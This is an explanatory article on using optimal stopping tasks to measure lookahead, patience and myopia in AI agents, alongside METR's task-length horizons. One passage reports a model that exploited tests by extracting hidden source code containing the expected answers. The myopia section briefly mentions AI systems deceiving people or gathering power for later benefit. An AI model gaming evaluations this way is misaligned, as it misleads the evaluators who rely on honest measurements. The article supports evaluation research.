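# Optimal stopping tasks as measures of planning horizon and patience in AI agents

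## Planning horizon, patience and myopia: the quantities to be measured

In an optimal stopping task, options or pieces of evidence arrive one after another, and an agent must decide when to stop and commit. For example, a person selling a house must accept or refuse each bid before knowing the next one. The best time to stop depends on what is still to come, so an agent's decision to stop or continue gives some information about how far ahead it looks and how much it minds waiting. Such tasks could therefore be used to measure both in AI agents.

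Suppose a job seeker will get ten offers, one a week, and can't go back to an offer after declining it. The seeker knows that each offer is equally likely to be worth any value from 0 to 100 points. The third offer is a 70. Whether it makes sense to decline it depends on how many later offers the seeker considers. The fourth offer alone is worth 50 on average, so a seeker who looks only one offer ahead should accept the 70. A seeker who considers the next three offers, and chooses optimally among them as they arrive, can expect about 69.5, still just under 70. The expected value rises to 74 with four offers and 82 with all seven that remain. So a seeker who declines the 70, and hasn't made a mistake, is acting as though at least four later offers matter.

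The 82 is the continuation value at that point, which is what the agent can expect to get if it declines the present option and continues. The threshold, which economists also call the reservation value, is the lowest option the agent accepts at a given point. An agent that plans well sets its threshold at the continuation value, so the threshold falls as the offers run out. The tenth offer is the deadline. No offers follow it, so the agent should accept it whatever its value.

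Some tasks allow recall, which means returning to an option passed over earlier, and many impose a penalty for each look. Suppose a flat hunter can return to any flat already seen, scores flats on the same scale of 0 to 100, and has a 70 as the best so far. Viewing one more flat raises the best score by 4.5 points on average, because most flats score below 70 and add nothing. Under the one-step rule (stop unless looking at exactly one more option is worth the penalty), the hunter goes on if the penalty for a viewing is 3 points and stops if it is 5.

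### Lookahead and patience

People who write about AI agents use "horizon" for at least four quantities. In the job example it means the planning horizon, or lookahead, which is the number of future steps whose consequences affect the current choice.

Patience is how little a reward loses in value to the agent by coming later. It is usually written as a discount factor g between 0 and 1, where a reward one step away counts for g times its face value and a reward two steps away for g². Over an endless future, these weights add up to 1/(1−g), counting an immediate reward as 1. This gives the common rule of thumb that a discount factor g corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1−g) steps, or ten steps for g = 0.9. The weights fall gradually, so an agent with g = 0.9 still gives a reward ten steps away about 35% of its full weight. The discount factor measures how much the agent would care about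 a reward ten steps away if it foresaw it, and doesn't establish that the agent plans that far ahead.

A seeker can be patient but plan only a short way ahead, or plan far ahead but be impatient. Suppose a perfectly patient seeker (g = 1) only ever compares the current offer with the next one. The next offer is worth 50 on average, so the seeker takes the 70. A second seeker plans without error over all seven remaining offers, but each week of delay reduces an offer's value to this seeker by a fifth (g = 0.8). Continuing is then also worth almost exactly 50, so taking the 70 is again the better choice.

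The second seeker plans far ahead but is impatient, yet at the third offer the two seekers have practically the same threshold. Their thresholds diverge near the end. With one offer left, the patient seeker still holds out for 50, while the impatient one accepts anything above 40.

### The horizon an observer fits

An observer usually sees only an agent's choices and must infer the planning horizon from them. To do this, the observer models how the agent plans and finds the horizon at which the model best reproduces those choices. This is the effective horizon, and it depends on the model as well as on the agent.

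Suppose a seeker declines a 70 at the third offer and, in another round of the same task, accepts a 78 there. If the observer models the seeker as perfectly patient, only a lookahead of four or five offers fits both choices. But a seeker who weighs all seven remaining offers and discounts by 3% a week would have a threshold of about 75 and make the same choices. That discount factor, 0.97, corresponds to a horizon of about 33 steps under the rule of thumb. The two choices therefore fit a horizon of four, seven or 33, depending on which quantity the observer means and what the model holds fixed, so an effective horizon is close to meaningless when reported without its model.

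### Task-length horizon

The horizon reported in the news is a fourth quantity, which differs from the other three more than they differ from one another. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit evaluation group METR, introduced this measure. They estimated it at around 50 minutes for the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 for the best models.

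METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

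METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that draws on The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tried the models on a few open-ended tasks. When it asked them to design AI evaluations its own staff could use, none of the designs was good enough. Foresight may matter a good deal in such work, but the tasks do not measure it separately.

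The growth in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributed the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks and to human completion times that are often guesses. Estimates also depend on how attempts that exploit the tests are scored. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did this, for instance by extracting hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

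*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when the reanalysis took failed human attempts into account.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

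### Why a long task is not a long lookahead

A week-long task horizon is a measure of task difficulty. METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run on its own, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It is an even poorer measure of how far ahead an agent plans, because an agent can complete many steps without choosing any of them for the sake of a distant one.

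Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that tests execution without planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to execute. The correct total after turn 40 doesn't depend on the word at turn 41, so a program with no lookahead could continue indefinitely.

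All but the two smallest models in the main experiment got the first step right every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Models that reason before answering did far better. In a version of the test that packs many steps into one turn, GPT-5 managed over 1,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, managed 432. These models date from 2025, so the counts are surely out of date, but the design of the test does not depend on them.

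The arithmetic shows where such gains can come from. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error. Its chance of a flawless run of n steps is p multiplied by itself n times, and this falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to about 693 steps. The model can complete a task ten times as long because it makes a tenth as many errors per step, without any change in its planning. These figures assume constant accuracy, but real models become less accurate as the run goes on. Sinha and colleagues traced part of this drop to the models' own earlier errors. When the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, models that do not reason before answering made more errors later, and larger models were also affected. This effect depends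 on earlier turns and does not involve planning ahead either.

A fair objection is that METR would not count a running sum as a long task. It reserves the term for work that can't be split among many people working in parallel, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

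This rules out the crudest way of getting a long horizon without lookahead, but the ability described is still memory. An agent that keeps good notes and fixes each fault as it comes up could finish a long debugging job while hardly looking ahead. Lookahead presumably helps more on other long tasks, such as those where an early design choice makes later work easy or impossible, so success on them is some evidence of it. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the score does not distinguish steps the agent chose with the end in view from steps it took as they came up.

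An agent's success on long tasks may be partly due to its harness, the surrounding software that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, distinguishes the agent from its harness and reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better one. A harness that keeps a written plan and gives the model one item at a time comes close to the running-sum experiment, since the plan is supplied from outside. A short task-length horizon also does not show that an agent's lookahead is short, because the agent might plan a whole week's work sensibly and then spoil it with a slip on the second day.

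### Myopia

Myopia is the property of not choosing, or not being trained, for the sake of later consequences. The word means little until one adds which consequences the agent leaves out. Under per-step myopia the agent ignores everything after the present step. A job seeker of this kind would take the very first offer, however poor, since later offers count for nothing. (The patient seeker who compares each offer with the next one looks a step further than that.)

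An agent with per-episode myopia ignores everything after the present episode. Chen and colleagues use "episode" to mean one complete attempt at a task, from its start to success, failure or time-out. If the episode is a week-long programming job, the agent can plan across the whole week and still be myopic, as long as nothing after the hand-in affects what it does.

Some safety researchers want AI systems that are myopic in one of these senses, because a system that does not pursue distant consequences would have less reason to deceive people or gather power now for a later benefit. A developer who claims that a system is myopic needs to test for this, and the system's task-length horizon, whether long or short, is not sufficient evidence.

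## How a deadline reveals lookahead: accept-or-wait tasks and the secretary problem

A test for myopia needs a task in which looking further ahead changes what the agent does. The job seeker's search, with ten offers, a fixed last week and no return to rejected offers, is such a task. Mathematicians call it the Cayley-Moser problem and usually describe it as selling an asset by a deadline, as Katriel (2025) does in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*.

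*Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) traces the problem to a lottery puzzle that Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws a ticket, looks at its value and either keeps it or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws. Cayley worked out the case of four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. One draw is worth 2.50 pounds on average, two are worth 3.17 and three 3.54. Four draws are worth the full 4 pounds, because the player can wait for the best ticket. Leo Moser revived the puzzle in 1956 and replaced the tickets with offers that can take any value between 0 and 1.

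### Working back from the deadline

In Moser's version, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The agent knows this and the number of offers, and it receives the value of the offer it accepts. Waiting carries no penalty, unlike in tasks that discount later rewards or charge for each look.

Let V(k) be the average payoff of an agent that plans perfectly and has k offers still to come. With one offer to come, there is nothing to decide, so V(1) = 0.5. With two to come, the agent should accept the first if it is above 0.5, the average value of the second. This happens half the time, and the accepted offers average 0.75. The other half of the time, the agent declines and gets 0.5 on average. V(2) is therefore halfway between 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625.

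The same reasoning leads from any V(k) to V(k+1). The next offer is below V(k) with probability V(k), in which case the agent declines it and can expect V(k) from the rest. With probability 1 − V(k) the offer is higher and the agent accepts it, for an average of (1 + V(k))/2. Adding the two cases gives

V(k+1) = V(k)² + (1 − V(k)) × (1 + V(k))/2 = (1 + V(k)²)/2.

Starting from 0.5, this formula gives 0.625, 0.695, 0.742, 0.775, 0.800, 0.820, 0.836, 0.850 and finally 0.861 for ten offers. The job seeker's continuation values of 69.5, 74 and 82 points are V(3), V(4) and V(7) multiplied by 100. The lecture slides *Optimal Stopping* give 0.625 and 0.695 as the fractions 5/8 and 89/128. No explicit formula for V(k) exists, but a pocket calculator is enough to compute the values.

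V(k) is also the best threshold when k offers remain after the present one. This method, backward induction, works back from the deadline, so the agent must know when the deadline is. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) also solves a version in which the number of offers is random. The best thresholds then depend on how likely the game is to end at each point, so a tester who leaves the number of offers vague has set a different problem from one with a known deadline.

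### An agent that looks h offers ahead

Suppose an agent looks only h offers ahead, treats the h-th as the last, and plans perfectly within that window. While more than h offers remain, it uses the threshold V(h), as if exactly h were left. Once the number remaining, k, is h or fewer, it can see the real deadline and uses V(k). Its threshold is therefore V(min(k, h)), which stays flat until the deadline comes within h offers and then falls.

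*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, defines the same procedure and calls it the "k-stage look-ahead rule". The chapter uses it as an easily computed approximation to the best rule for problems too large to solve in full. Here it serves as a model of a short-sighted agent. The thresholds and payoffs below are original calculations from Moser's formula, not published results.

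| Offers still to come | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.850 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.836 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.820 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
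| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a ten-offer game, an agent with a horizon of h = 9 has full lookahead. Thresholds for different horizons differ most at the first offer. If that offer is 0.76, an agent with a horizon of four or less accepts it and an agent with a horizon of five or more declines. Once three offers remain, agents with horizons of three and nine behave identically. Choices on the last few offers therefore don't help distinguish long horizons, although the approaching deadline affects decisions most there.

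Short lookahead can make an agent stop too early but never too late. Ferguson's chapter points out that when a k-stage lookahead rule calls for continuing, continuing is optimal, because the agent has already found a plan at least as good as stopping. So if an agent declines a 0.90 at the first of ten offers, no planning horizon explains the choice, and the tester should look for a slip, a misunderstanding or a different goal. Early stopping is harder to interpret, because impatience and other causes can also lower an agent's threshold.

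### Why the payoff hides the horizon

Comparing average payoffs instead of thresholds would be simpler. The same two-case sum gives these averages, with the agent's actual threshold t in place of the best one. If the agent receives W on average after declining, its expected payoff before seeing the current offer is tW + (1 − t²)/2. For h = 1, the threshold is 0.5 at every offer before the last, and each additional offer moves the average payoff halfway from its previous value to 0.75.

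| Lookahead h | Average payoff in the ten-offer game | Share of the full-lookahead payoff | Average position of the accepted offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 94% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 97% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.856 | 99% | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.861 | 100% | 4.6 |

An agent that looks three offers ahead earns 97% of what an agent with full lookahead earns. Ferguson's chapter describes two- and three-stage rules as "often quite good", which makes lookahead hard to measure from the score.

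The loss is small because a low threshold hurts the agent only when an offer falls between it and the better threshold, and the agent then loses only the difference between that offer and what waiting would have brought. Agents with h = 3 and h = 9 that face the same ten offers choose differently in about 37% of games. In those games the h = 3 agent earns 0.068 less on average, which is 0.025 less when averaged over all games.

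Individual payoffs vary far more than that, so a tester would need about 200 games from each agent before the expected difference in average payoffs reached two standard errors, a common minimum for treating a difference as real. If the tester can rely on the agents not to make mistakes, looking at their choices would reveal a difference between them after about three games on average.

A lower payoff can also come from occasional lapses rather than short lookahead. An agent that plans perfectly in 13 games out of 14 but blindly takes the first offer in the other averages about 0.836, the same as an agent that looks three offers ahead and never slips. The first agent's thresholds in those 13 games would show full lookahead.

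The average position of the accepted offer distinguishes the horizons better than the payoff does, since it more than doubles between h = 1 and h = 9. But it reduces a schedule of thresholds to one number, so different schedules can produce the same average. Testers learn more by recording every offer, the agent's decision, and the number of offers left.

### How resolution fades

Even thresholds become less informative as the horizon grows. By Moser's formula, the gap between neighbouring thresholds is

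V(k+1) − V(k) = (1 − V(k))²/2.

The thresholds for horizons of one and two differ by 0.125, so one random offer in eight falls between them. V(10) exceeds V(9) by only 0.011, so about one offer in 90 separates horizons of nine and ten.

*Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) gives bounds that show how this continues. The paper treats the goal as getting the lowest number, so its value corresponds to 1 − V(k), which lies between 2/(k + H + 2) and 2/(k + H + 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. With 100 offers to come, V is about 0.981, and one more offer adds less than 0.0002. For large k, the gain from one more offer is roughly 2/k², so doubling the horizon makes neighbouring horizons about four times as hard to tell apart.

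Suppose a tester has measured an agent's early threshold to within 0.01 in a game with many offers. A threshold of 0.62 then fits only a horizon of two, and 0.85 fits only a horizon of nine, but 0.92 fits any horizon from 18 to 23. In a ten-offer game, no agent can look more than nine offers ahead, so the task also can't distinguish an agent that could plan nine steps from one that could plan ninety.

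The problem is worse when offers can take only a few values. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Hill (2009) analyzes a game in which a player rolls a die up to five times and receives the number showing when he stops. With the best play, he can expect an average of 3.5 with one roll left and 4.25 with two left. The best rule is to stop on a 5 or 6 in any of the first three rolls, and on a 4, 5 or 6 in the fourth.

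An agent that looks two rolls ahead follows exactly this rule, because it has a threshold of 4.25 and so declines a 4 and accepts a 5. With four rolls to come, the perfect threshold is 4.94, which leads to the same choices. This game therefore can't distinguish between horizons of two, three and four, however many times the agent plays it. If a sixth roll is added, the five rolls remaining after the first are worth 5.13, so a perfect planner declines a 5 on the first roll, while agents with shorter horizons still accept it.

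A scale of whole points from 0 to 100 is much finer, but it has the same defect when agents look many offers ahead. If all 101 values are equally likely, agents that look 13 and 14 offers ahead have early thresholds of 89.03 and 89.68. Both accept a 90 and decline an 89, so no offer can distinguish them.

Testers can counter some of this by changing the distribution of offers. Katriel studies a version in which offers arrive at random times, and solves it for exponentially distributed offers, where low offers are common and there is no upper limit. The threshold then rises with the logarithm of the number of offers expected before the deadline. When that number is large, each doubling raises the threshold by about 0.69 times the average offer, whether from 50 to 100 or from 500 to 1,000. With uniform offers, doubling the number from 100 to 200 raises the threshold by less than 0.01.

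The exponential version helps a tester who chooses the offers or asks the agent to state its threshold. It doesn't help much when offers are drawn at random, because very high offers are rare and few would fall between the thresholds of two far-sighted agents.

### The secretary problem

In the secretary problem, the best-known stopping task, an employer interviews a known number n of applicants in random order. The employer must accept or reject each one on the spot and cannot recall anyone rejected. The employer learns only how the applicants seen so far rank against each other, not their individual values. Hiring anyone other than the best of all n applicants counts as a failure.

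An applicant who is worse than an earlier one cannot be the best, so the employer should consider only those who beat everyone before them. Hill calls such an observation a record. An early record is weak evidence that an applicant is the best overall, since the first applicant is always a record. The best strategy is therefore to skip the first r applicants and then accept the next record.

The chance of success follows in three steps. Take an applicant at some position j after the first r. This applicant is the best of all with probability 1/n. The employer gets as far as position j only if nobody between r and j was a record, which means that the best of the first j − 1 applicants was among the r who were skipped. That has probability r/(j − 1). Multiplying the two probabilities and adding over all positions after r gives

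P(r) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r+1) + ... + 1/(n−1)].

For ten applicants, skipping the first three is best and succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1/3 + 1/4 + ... + 1/9), or 39.9%. Skipping four is almost as good, at 39.8%. For large n, if x is the fraction skipped, the chance of success approaches −x ln(x). This is highest at x = 1/e, or about 0.37, where the chance of success is also about 37%. Under this "37% rule", an employer with 100 applicants should skip 37 and then take the next one who is better than everyone before them.

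It is also hard to infer an agent's rule from its success rate in this task. With 100 applicants, the best rule succeeds 37.1% of the time, but skipping any number from 30 to 45 still succeeds at least 36% of the time. In *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem*, Seong (2025) simulated eight rules 10,000 times each. Some used a fixed cutoff, one moved the cutoff according to how many records had appeared, and another sometimes accepted an early record at random. With 100 values drawn from a uniform distribution, all eight succeeded between 36.3% and 37.5% of the time, and random variation could account for most of that spread. The average stopping position varied more, from 70 to 79.

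The 37% rule is a correct benchmark only if the agent sees nothing but ranks. An agent that sees actual values and knows their distribution can do much better, since a 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 is probably the best whenever it appears. Ferguson cites John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller's result that such an agent can pick the highest value at least 58% of the time. A tester who shows scores from a known range and marks the agent against the 37% rule would penalise good decisions.

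A single stopping point can also mislead about the process behind it. Ferguson tells how the astronomer Johannes Kepler, looking for a second wife after 1611, interviewed all eleven candidates and chose the fifth. He had also gone back to the fourth, who turned him down because he had waited too long. With eleven candidates, the best rule is to skip four and start accepting at the fifth, so an observer who knew only that Kepler chose the fifth would have wrongly inferred that he followed this rule.

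### Short lookahead with ranks only

The limited-lookahead agent carries over to this task, and the results for it are again original calculations. Suppose the applicant at position k is a record and the agent looks h applicants ahead, treating the one at position k + h as the last. If it accepts now, it expects to succeed when no better applicant appears in the window, which has probability k/(k+h). If it waits and takes the next record, it expects to succeed when exactly one record appears in the window. That probability is k/(k+h) multiplied by the sum

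1/k + 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/(k+h−1).

The agent therefore keeps rejecting applicants as long as this sum is greater than 1. The sum is close to the natural logarithm of (k + h)/k, which equals 1 when k + h = ek, or k = h/(e − 1), so the agent skips roughly 0.58h applicants. The cutoff grows with h until h is about 0.63n, when the agent's window reaches the real end of the sequence and the cutoff stays at the usual n/e.

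With ten applicants, an agent that looks one ahead (h = 1) accepts the first applicant and succeeds 10% of the time. With h = 2, it skips the first applicant and succeeds 28.3% of the time. With h = 3 or 4, it skips the first two and succeeds 36.6% of the time. With h = 5 or more, it skips the first three, as the perfect planner does. The pattern is easier to see with 100 applicants.

| Lookahead h, with n = 100 | Applicants skipped | Chance of getting the best |
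|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 12 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 23 | 34.2% |
| 60 | 35 | 37.1% |
| 63 to 99 | 37 | 37.1% |

When the horizon is very short, success depends on lookahead more strongly than payoff does in the Cayley-Moser game. But each game yields only a win or a loss, so measuring the success rate precisely takes many games. Separating an agent with h = 40 from one with full lookahead by two standard errors would take more than 2,000 games from each. The two agents' choices differ whenever a record appears between positions 24 and 37, which happens in 38% of games.

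The secretary problem has one advantage over Moser's game for measuring long horizons. Each additional step of lookahead moves the cutoff by about 0.58 applicants, whether the horizon is five or fifty, while the thresholds in Moser's game get closer together as the horizon grows. This advantage ends at a horizon of 0.63n, where n is the number of applicants, because all longer horizons produce the same cutoff. Measuring horizons of up to 50 steps therefore takes at least about 80 applicants. Only the agent's responses to records, meaning applicants better than all earlier ones, carry information, because rejecting an applicant who can't be the best requires no foresight. A sequence of 100 applicants contains about five records on average, and one of them is always the first applicant.

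The horizon also depends on what counts as a step. The calculations above treat each applicant as a step, and a one-step agent then does very badly. Ferguson describes an alternative, due to Eugene Dynkin, in which the agent may stop only at records and a step runs from one record to the next. The one-step rule then compares accepting the current record with accepting the next one, wherever it falls in the rest of the sequence, and this rule is optimal. With 100 applicants, the same behaviour therefore corresponds to a horizon of one record or of at least 63 applicants. An agent that uses Dynkin's rule makes a single comparison but still has to take into account everything up to the deadline.

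An agent may also have learned the answer. The 37% rule appears in textbooks and popular articles, so a person or language model that recognises the problem can skip the first 37% of options and take the next one that beats all the earlier ones, without looking ahead. A perfect cutoff in the standard version is therefore weak evidence of planning. Moser's game is also well known, but its solution is harder to memorise because the agent needs a different threshold for each number of offers left, and all the thresholds change when the distribution of offers changes.

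## Search with a cost or a discount: which tasks measure patience and which measure nothing about lookahead

In Moser's game, the agent has to stop because the offers run out. Many other searches have no deadline, and the agent stops because it wants its reward soon or because each further look costs something. A tester can learn less about lookahead from these searches, and one common design reveals nothing about it.

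### McCall's job search

John McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970) sets out a basic model of search without a deadline. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period from a known distribution. The worker can accept it and earn that wage for ever, or reject it, collect unemployment benefit and wait for the next offer. The worker discounts later payments by a factor g per period.

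After a rejection, the worker faces the same wage distribution as before and has no deadline, so the continuation value and the threshold stay constant. QuantEcon's online lecture *Job Search I* works through a case with wages from 10 to 60, a benefit of 25 and g = 0.99, where the threshold is about 47.3. The threshold rises if the worker is more patient or the benefit is higher.

Now suppose that offers are uniform between 0 and 1 and there is no benefit. An agent that rejects an offer will, one period later, have the better of two things: a new offer X, or waiting again, which is worth t. The threshold is the value of that prospect today,

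t = g × E[max(X, t)],

where E stands for the average. By the same two-case sum as in Moser's game, the average on the right is (1 + t²)/2. This gives gt² − 2t + g = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − g²))/g.

*Applications*, another chapter of Ferguson's textbook, includes the version with a one-off payment as an exercise. A permanent wage leads to the same threshold because it scales the values of accepting and waiting by the same factor.

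| Discount factor g | Threshold t | Average number of offers seen | Rule-of-thumb horizon 1/(1−g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.627 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.868 | 7.6 | 100 |

Solving the formula for the discount factor gives g = 2t/(1 + t²). A tester who finds that an agent's threshold is between 0.617 and 0.637 can infer that its discount factor is between about 0.894 and 0.906.

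This only works if the tester can assume that the agent looks far ahead. As in the ten-offer search, a perfectly patient agent that looks one offer ahead can pass for a far-sighted agent with g = 0.8, since both have a threshold of 0.5. If it looks two offers ahead, its threshold is 0.625, almost the same as that of a far-sighted agent with g = 0.9. Because there is no deadline, such agents' thresholds stay constant, so no number of rounds with the same kind of offers will distinguish them. Changing the distribution of offers can. If offers are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the patient one-step agent has a threshold of 1 and the far-sighted agent with g = 0.8 has a threshold of 1.20.

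Income during the search can also mislead a tester. In a game with permanent wages, an agent with g = 0.8 that receives 0.5 for every period it waits accepts no wage below 0.69. A tester who overlooked the income would conclude that g was 0.94.

The opposite error is to mistake a patient AI agent for an impatient one, which can happen if the agent expects someone to cut the game short without warning. *Applications* includes a search with a random deadline, where the threshold equation is the same, except that the probability of getting another offer replaces g. If there is a 10% chance after each rejection that no more offers come, a perfectly patient agent accepts anything above 0.627.

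Discounting can also come from the task's rules. If every rejection shrinks all later payoffs by 10%, and the agent adds no impatience of its own, the tester knows that g = 0.9 and can use the threshold to estimate lookahead instead. Agents that look one, two and three offers ahead have thresholds of 0.450, 0.541 and 0.582, compared with 0.627 for full lookahead. These thresholds span a narrow range, and those for lookaheads of six or more all lie within 0.008 of each other.

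Kim and Perchet (2026), in *Effective Horizons for Prophet Inequalities with Discounted I.I.D. Rewards*, add up the discount weights of all the offers and call the total, B, the effective horizon. B shows how much future the discount leaves. It is a property of the task, unlike the effective horizon that an observer fits to an agent's choices. With g = 0.8, the total is 4.46 for ten offers and 5 for an endless supply, so extending the game beyond ten offers gives an agent little more future to plan for.

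Kim and Perchet also use B to define a rule that needs no planning, which accepts any offer in the top 1/B of the distribution. In an endless game this means the top 1 − g, or the top tenth for g = 0.9. For any distribution, the rule earns at least 1/(1 + g) (about 53% for g = 0.9) of what a "prophet" who sees every offer in advance would earn, and no other rule can guarantee more. It does badly on uniform offers, averaging 0.5 for every g, the same as taking the first offer. The best threshold for g = 0.9 averages 0.696.

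### Recall and a fixed cost

The flat hunter introduced earlier can return to any flat already seen and pays c for each viewing. Let z be the score at which one more viewing is worth exactly what it costs:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a new flat beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats z by (1 − z)/2 on average. Setting the expected gain equal to the viewing cost gives (1 − z)²/2 = c, so z = 1 − √(2c) as long as c is no more than a half. On the 100-point scale, a viewing cost of 3 gives z = 75.5 and a cost of 5 gives z = 68.4. The earlier hunter's best flat, a 70, lies between these two thresholds.

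The one-step rule uses only the expected gain from the next viewing, but planning further ahead cannot improve on it. Suppose the best score so far is above z. The next viewing then adds less than c on average. Since the best score can never fall, every later viewing also adds less than c on average, whatever scores turn up in the meantime. Even an adaptive plan for further viewings therefore costs more than it gains on average. If the best score is below z, the next viewing alone adds more than c on average, so stopping would be a mistake.

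*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the general condition. The one-step rule is optimal if, once stopping is the better choice under that rule, it would remain so whatever came next. Searches with no limit also require mild extra conditions. When these conditions hold, an agent that looks two or twenty steps ahead makes the same choices as one that looks a single step ahead.

A perfect score on this task therefore shows that the agent can weigh an average gain against a cost, but an agent that looks only one step ahead can achieve it. Limiting the number of viewings doesn't make the task a test of longer lookahead, because the threshold stays at z right up to the last viewing.

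Taking away recall makes the task informative without changing the best policy. *Applications* shows that, with no deadline, z is the best threshold with or without recall, since a searcher who plans well never wants to go back to an offer it declined. But a one-step agent without recall compares the offer in hand with the average of the next one, less the cost. At a cost of 3 its threshold is 47, far below 75.5. If the current offer is a 70, an agent with recall needs to look only one step ahead to see that it should continue. Without recall it needs to look six ahead, because a lookahead of five gives a threshold of 69.7 and a lookahead of six gives 71.3. (An agent that knows the equation for z can skip all this and solve it directly.)

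Recall also helps a tester tell impatience from short lookahead. Suppose an agent that discounts can search with recall, and each look is free but takes one period. Under the one-step rule, it stops once its best score m is at least g(1 + m²)/2, the same condition that defines McCall's threshold t. The best score can only rise, so the one-step rule is again optimal, and agents with any lookahead of one or more share the same threshold. The perfectly patient one-step agent, which took anything above 0.5 without recall, now keeps looking as long as a better offer is possible. With recall, a threshold of 0.5 therefore means that g = 0.8. Testers should allow recall to measure patience and forbid it to measure lookahead.

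### Pandora's box

In all these searches the options come from a single distribution. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) lets the options differ. Its searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and distribution of prizes. She chooses which box to open next as well as when to stop, and she keeps the best prize she has found. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of boxes.

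Weitzman's example is a research department that needs one new production process. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7, yet the best plan starts with omega. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. The department stops searching if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails.

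The general solution gives each box an index, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. Without delays, the index is the z that solves the flat hunter's equation for that box's cost and prizes. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest index, and stop when her best prize exceeds the index of every closed box. With delays, omega's index is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8.

Weitzman found it remarkable that each box's index depends only on that box. The index reflects only the "myopic gain" from opening the box and then stopping. An agent with fifty boxes can calculate each index separately and sort them, so perfect play is not evidence that it worked through sequences of openings.

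The task does expose a cruder agent that starts with whichever box is worth most on its own, because that agent would open alpha first. This mistake lowers the payoff by less than 1%, so a tester would have to record the order in which the agent opens the boxes to notice it.

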